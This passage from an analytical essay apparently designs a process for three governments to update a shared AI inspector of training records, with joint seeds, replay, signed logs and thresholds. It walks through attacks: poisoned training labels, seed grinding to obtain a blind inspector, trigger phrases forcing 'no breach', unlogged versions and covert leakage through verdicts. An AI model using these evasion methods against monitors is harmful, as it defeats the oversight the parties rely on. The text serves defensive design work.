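6. Versions 7 and 8 judge the shared and private test records, and the parties examine every verdict that changed.
7. The parties sign a list of hashes covering the weights, settings, rules, training inputs and test results. The list includes a version number and an expiry date.
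8. They enter the release in a transparency log. Each party runs a witness, and a release needs all three cosignatures.
9. After a waiting period of three days, the inspection machines check the signatures, the log proof and the version number, then switch to version 8 at an agreed time.
10. The parties keep version 7 and the records that version 8 judges, in case they need to go back.

For the joint seed, each party chooses a long random number and first publishes only its hash. Once all three hashes are public, the parties reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and compute

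*s* = *r*_A ⊕ *r*_B ⊕ *r*_C,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If even one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until the others had published their hashes, nobody can control or predict *s*. The parties have to fix the training data first, because otherwise someone could choose examples to suit a known seed.

The last party to reveal its number can work out *s* before the others. If it dislikes the result, it can withhold its number and hope for a better draw. To prevent this, each party could split its number into two parts after the hashes are public and give one part to each of the others, who could then recover the number together. A party that handed over false parts could still spoil the draw, but the recovered number would not match its hash, so the others would know who did it.

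B and C can probably replay every step instead of relying on a random sample. At the speed Gensyn reported for Open-1B, a model of that size could train on 100 million tokens in about eight GPU-hours, or about an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. B and C would also need to have replayed the training of every earlier version, back to a first set of random weights generated from a public seed. For a model like Open-1B, the first training run would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, which governments could afford.

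In step 6, suppose the two versions disagree on 240 of 100,000 shared test records. If 225 of those are split-up training runs that only version 8 recognizes, the update is doing what A intended. The other 15 still need an explanation. If 12 of them are B's records and have changed from "breach" to "no breach", the parties should re-examine B's examples.

Private tests help because the other parties can't train the inspector to pass tests they haven't seen. If the owner of the tests has hashed them into a Merkle tree, it can reveal one suspicious record and prove that the record was in the set before version 8 existed, while keeping the rest private.

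To return to version 7, the parties would have to release its weights again as version 9, because the machines reject older version numbers to prevent rollback attacks. They can prepare and test that file in advance but should sign it only when they need it. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the signed file could use it to undo the update.

### Seven attacks on the release

The table assumes that two signatures are enough for a release.

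| Attack | What can catch it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs with C's key | The second signature | A or B could supply it |
| Malware changes the examples on A's training machine | Replay by B and C | A fault common to all three parties' software |
| An insider at B submits poisoned examples | Review of the data and comparison of verdicts | Harmless-looking examples and unknown triggers |
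| A chooses a seed that favors it | The joint draw | A backdoor already in the starting weights |
| A and B prepare a special version for B's data center | The log and C's witness | B may load another file on machines it controls |
| C withholds the update | The expiry date and the log | C gains time |
| A and B vote to change what counts as a breach | Nothing, though C can see the change | The whole attack |

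A stolen signing key would be useful mainly to another party. If B obtained C's key, it could supply both signatures for a version C had never seen. C should therefore store its witness key separately from its signing key. C's witness would still cosign the log entry, since witnesses don't judge releases, but C could read the entry during the three-day waiting period and object. The others might not believe the key was stolen, because C could say the same about a release it had approved and now regretted.

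Malware on A's training machine could swap a file of examples during training, as SUNSPOT swapped a source file during the build. B and C would replay the run from the published examples, so their hashes would differ from A's at the first affected step. Replay would still not detect a backdoor in the arithmetic library if all three parties used the same one, such as Gensyn's RepOps. Writing a separate library for each party would take a lot of work, but each library would only have to support one small model.

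Poisoned examples are harder to catch. Going by the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an insider at B might need only about 250 falsely labeled records to protect B. Replay would not expose them once the parties had approved the data, and comparing verdicts would expose them only if the tests contained similar records.

The parties could limit the damage by training three versions of the inspector, each without one party's examples, and checking each party's records with the version that wasn't trained on its examples. B's poisoned examples could then no longer protect B. They could still protect A, so the method fails if A and B poison the data for each other. The extra training would take little compute, but each version would need its own line of starting weights, because version 7 has already been trained on everyone's examples. The three versions would also apply slightly different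 standards, and the party inspected by the strictest one would probably complain.

In such a case, people may be a better source of evidence than the weights, because someone who prepared or approved the false labels might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to help verify many kinds of claims.

Choosing the seed would let a trainer cheat without falsifying anything. Suppose one training run in 200 produces an inspector that overlooks a certain kind of record. A trainer who secretly tried 1,000 seeds would find about five such inspectors and could offer any of them with an accurate training record. Drawing the seed jointly allows the trainer only one attempt. It also prevents the trainer from hiding a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues.

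Suppose A and B both sign a special version for the machines in B's data center. If those machines require a log proof with all three cosignatures, the special version must appear in the log, where C will see it. B might instead bypass the check and load an unlogged file on its own cluster. In Cankaya's arrangement, the other two clusters would still run the logged version, and any difference between the clusters' verdicts would block the result.

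B could then blame a malfunction. Cankaya points out that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The parties need to decide in advance how many unexplained faults they will accept and what access investigators get once that limit is passed, because treating every fault as cheating would wreck the agreement and excusing every fault would invite more.

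C could withhold the update by refusing to sign it, or by signing it and then keeping it out of its own data center. Once version 7 expires, the other parties know that C's machines are out of date. The machines should then raise an alarm but keep working. If they stopped, C could escape inspection just by waiting.

C may gain little from the delay. It has already handed over hashes of its records, so a later version of the inspector can examine the same records. C fails the check if it has deleted any of them. The delay would matter more if the violation did lasting harm before anyone noticed it.

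No technical step stops the seventh attack. Suppose A and B vote to exempt training runs for weather research, which both conduct on a large scale. The examples agree with the new rule, the seed is random, every replay matches, both signatures are genuine and the log is complete. C can see exactly what A and B have done but can't prevent it.

A and B could also relabel borderline cases over several releases without changing the written rules. If each release changes 0.3% of the verdicts in the same direction, ten releases can change about 3%, even though no comparison between consecutive releases looks alarming. The parties should therefore use a fixed set of records to compare each new version with the first one they approved, as well as with the previous one.

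### Two signatures or three

A majority rule lets two allies redirect the inspector against the third party. Under a unanimous rule, any one party can keep the inspector out of date by refusing every update. The table compares the two rules under illustrative assumptions: each key has a 0.05 probability of being stolen, each party has a 0.1 probability of refusing or being unable to sign a given update, and these events are independent.

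| | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties needed to redirect the inspector | 2 | 3 |
| Parties needed to block an update | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that thieves get enough keys | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Chance that an update fails to get enough signatures | 2.8% | 27% |

These figures favor the majority rule for routine updates, but they rely on the weak assumption that the parties decide independently. If A and B are allies, they may approve everything together, which makes C's signature irrelevant. A unanimous rule lets C block their updates, but it also lets whichever party benefits most from the inspector's current weaknesses block the fixes.

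The parties could require all three signatures to change what counts as a breach, but only two to retrain the classifier under an unchanged definition. However, a classifier learns what counts as a breach from examples, so retraining can change the definition in practice. To guard against this, the parties could agree on a set of reference cases. A new version would need all three signatures if it changed the verdict on any of these cases, or on more than, say, 0.5% of the wider test set.

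C should also have a way to object to a majority decision. For instance, the rules could let each party delay a release once, for two weeks, by publishing a specific record that it thinks the new version judges wrongly. C could use this to expose a mistake but not to block updates indefinitely.

### When an update seems too urgent for the full process

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, the company that analyzed SUNSPOT, sent its customers' Windows computers a file describing suspicious behavior for its security software to look for. The file supplied 21 values but the software expected 20, so the software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. A faulty checking program had approved the file. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, because machines that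 kept crashing could not reliably download a correction.

Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike. The company sent these files by a fast route because new attacks appear constantly. Even customers who had chosen to stay a version behind on the main software received the file at once. Releasing the file to a small group of machines first would have exposed the fault with much less damage. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such files.

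An inspector's owners might want a similar fast route if someone discovered a phrase that made the inspector answer "no breach". But they have less reason to hurry than a security company does, because security software has to recognize an attack before it does damage, while an inspector of stored records can judge them again next week. If the records must be kept for a year, releasing version 8 two weeks late delays the discovery of a violation but does not prevent it. Speed matters more when a violation, such as copying a dangerous model to a secret site, would be hard to reverse.

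For those cases, the parties could adopt a temporary measure that doesn't change the weights. They could add the phrase to a short, readable list and send any record containing it for closer examination. Since reviewers could read the entry, two signatures could be enough to approve it. The entry could expire after 30 days unless the parties renewed it.

A staged release is awkward if all three clusters have to agree, since clusters running different versions would sometimes disagree for innocent reasons. Each cluster could instead run version 8 alongside version 7 for several days, with only version 7's verdicts counting. The parties would then see any crashes or unexpected verdicts before they depended on the new version.

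### One shared inspector or three separate ones

So far the three governments have shared one inspector, which holds them all to the same standard. They can pool their reviewers and test records to examine one file. No party can quietly make the inspector harsher toward its rivals, and clusters that run the same weights with repeatable arithmetic should give identical verdicts.

But parties that share an inspector also share its weaknesses. A backdoor that B plants will affect everyone's inspections of B. Each party also has a copy of the weights, so B can test disguised records in private until it finds one that passes. Apple's plan had a similar problem. Its fingerprinting program was already on people's phones, and within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made images whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated pictures. Re-examining old records with newer software, as Cankaya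 proposes, would reduce B's advantage.

If each party builds its own inspector, it doesn't have to trust anyone else's training data, seed or starting weights. B can't practice against an inspector it has never seen. A backdoor in one inspector need not affect the others, as long as the parties didn't all start from the same public model or buy examples from the same supplier. If each of three inspectors missed 10% of violations and their mistakes were independent, 0.1% of violations would get past all three.

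The drawback is frequent disagreement. Suppose each inspector raises a false alarm on 1% of honest records, again independently. Among 1,000 honest records, a shared inspector would raise about 10 false alarms, while three separate ones would disagree on about 30 records. Under the rule that all the clusters must agree, each disagreement would start an investigation.

A could also use a secret inspector to spy on B. It might train the inspector to answer "breach" whenever one of B's records mentioned a valuable engineering method. Over 1,000 records, A could learn the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions about B's work, even though every output was a permitted answer.

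A combination would probably work better than either design alone. The shared inspector would give the official verdicts. Each party could also run a private inspector, but it could only send a limited number of records for closer joint examination. With a limit of 20 records in every 1,000, the choice of records could reveal at most about 138 bits, rather than 1,000 with no limit. Honest parties would have a second chance to catch what a backdoor in the shared inspector had hidden, and a false alarm from a private inspector would use up one of its owner's requests without accusing anyone. B would still have to let weights it had never examined process its secrets, and would depend on the isolation of the computers to keep any other information from leaving.
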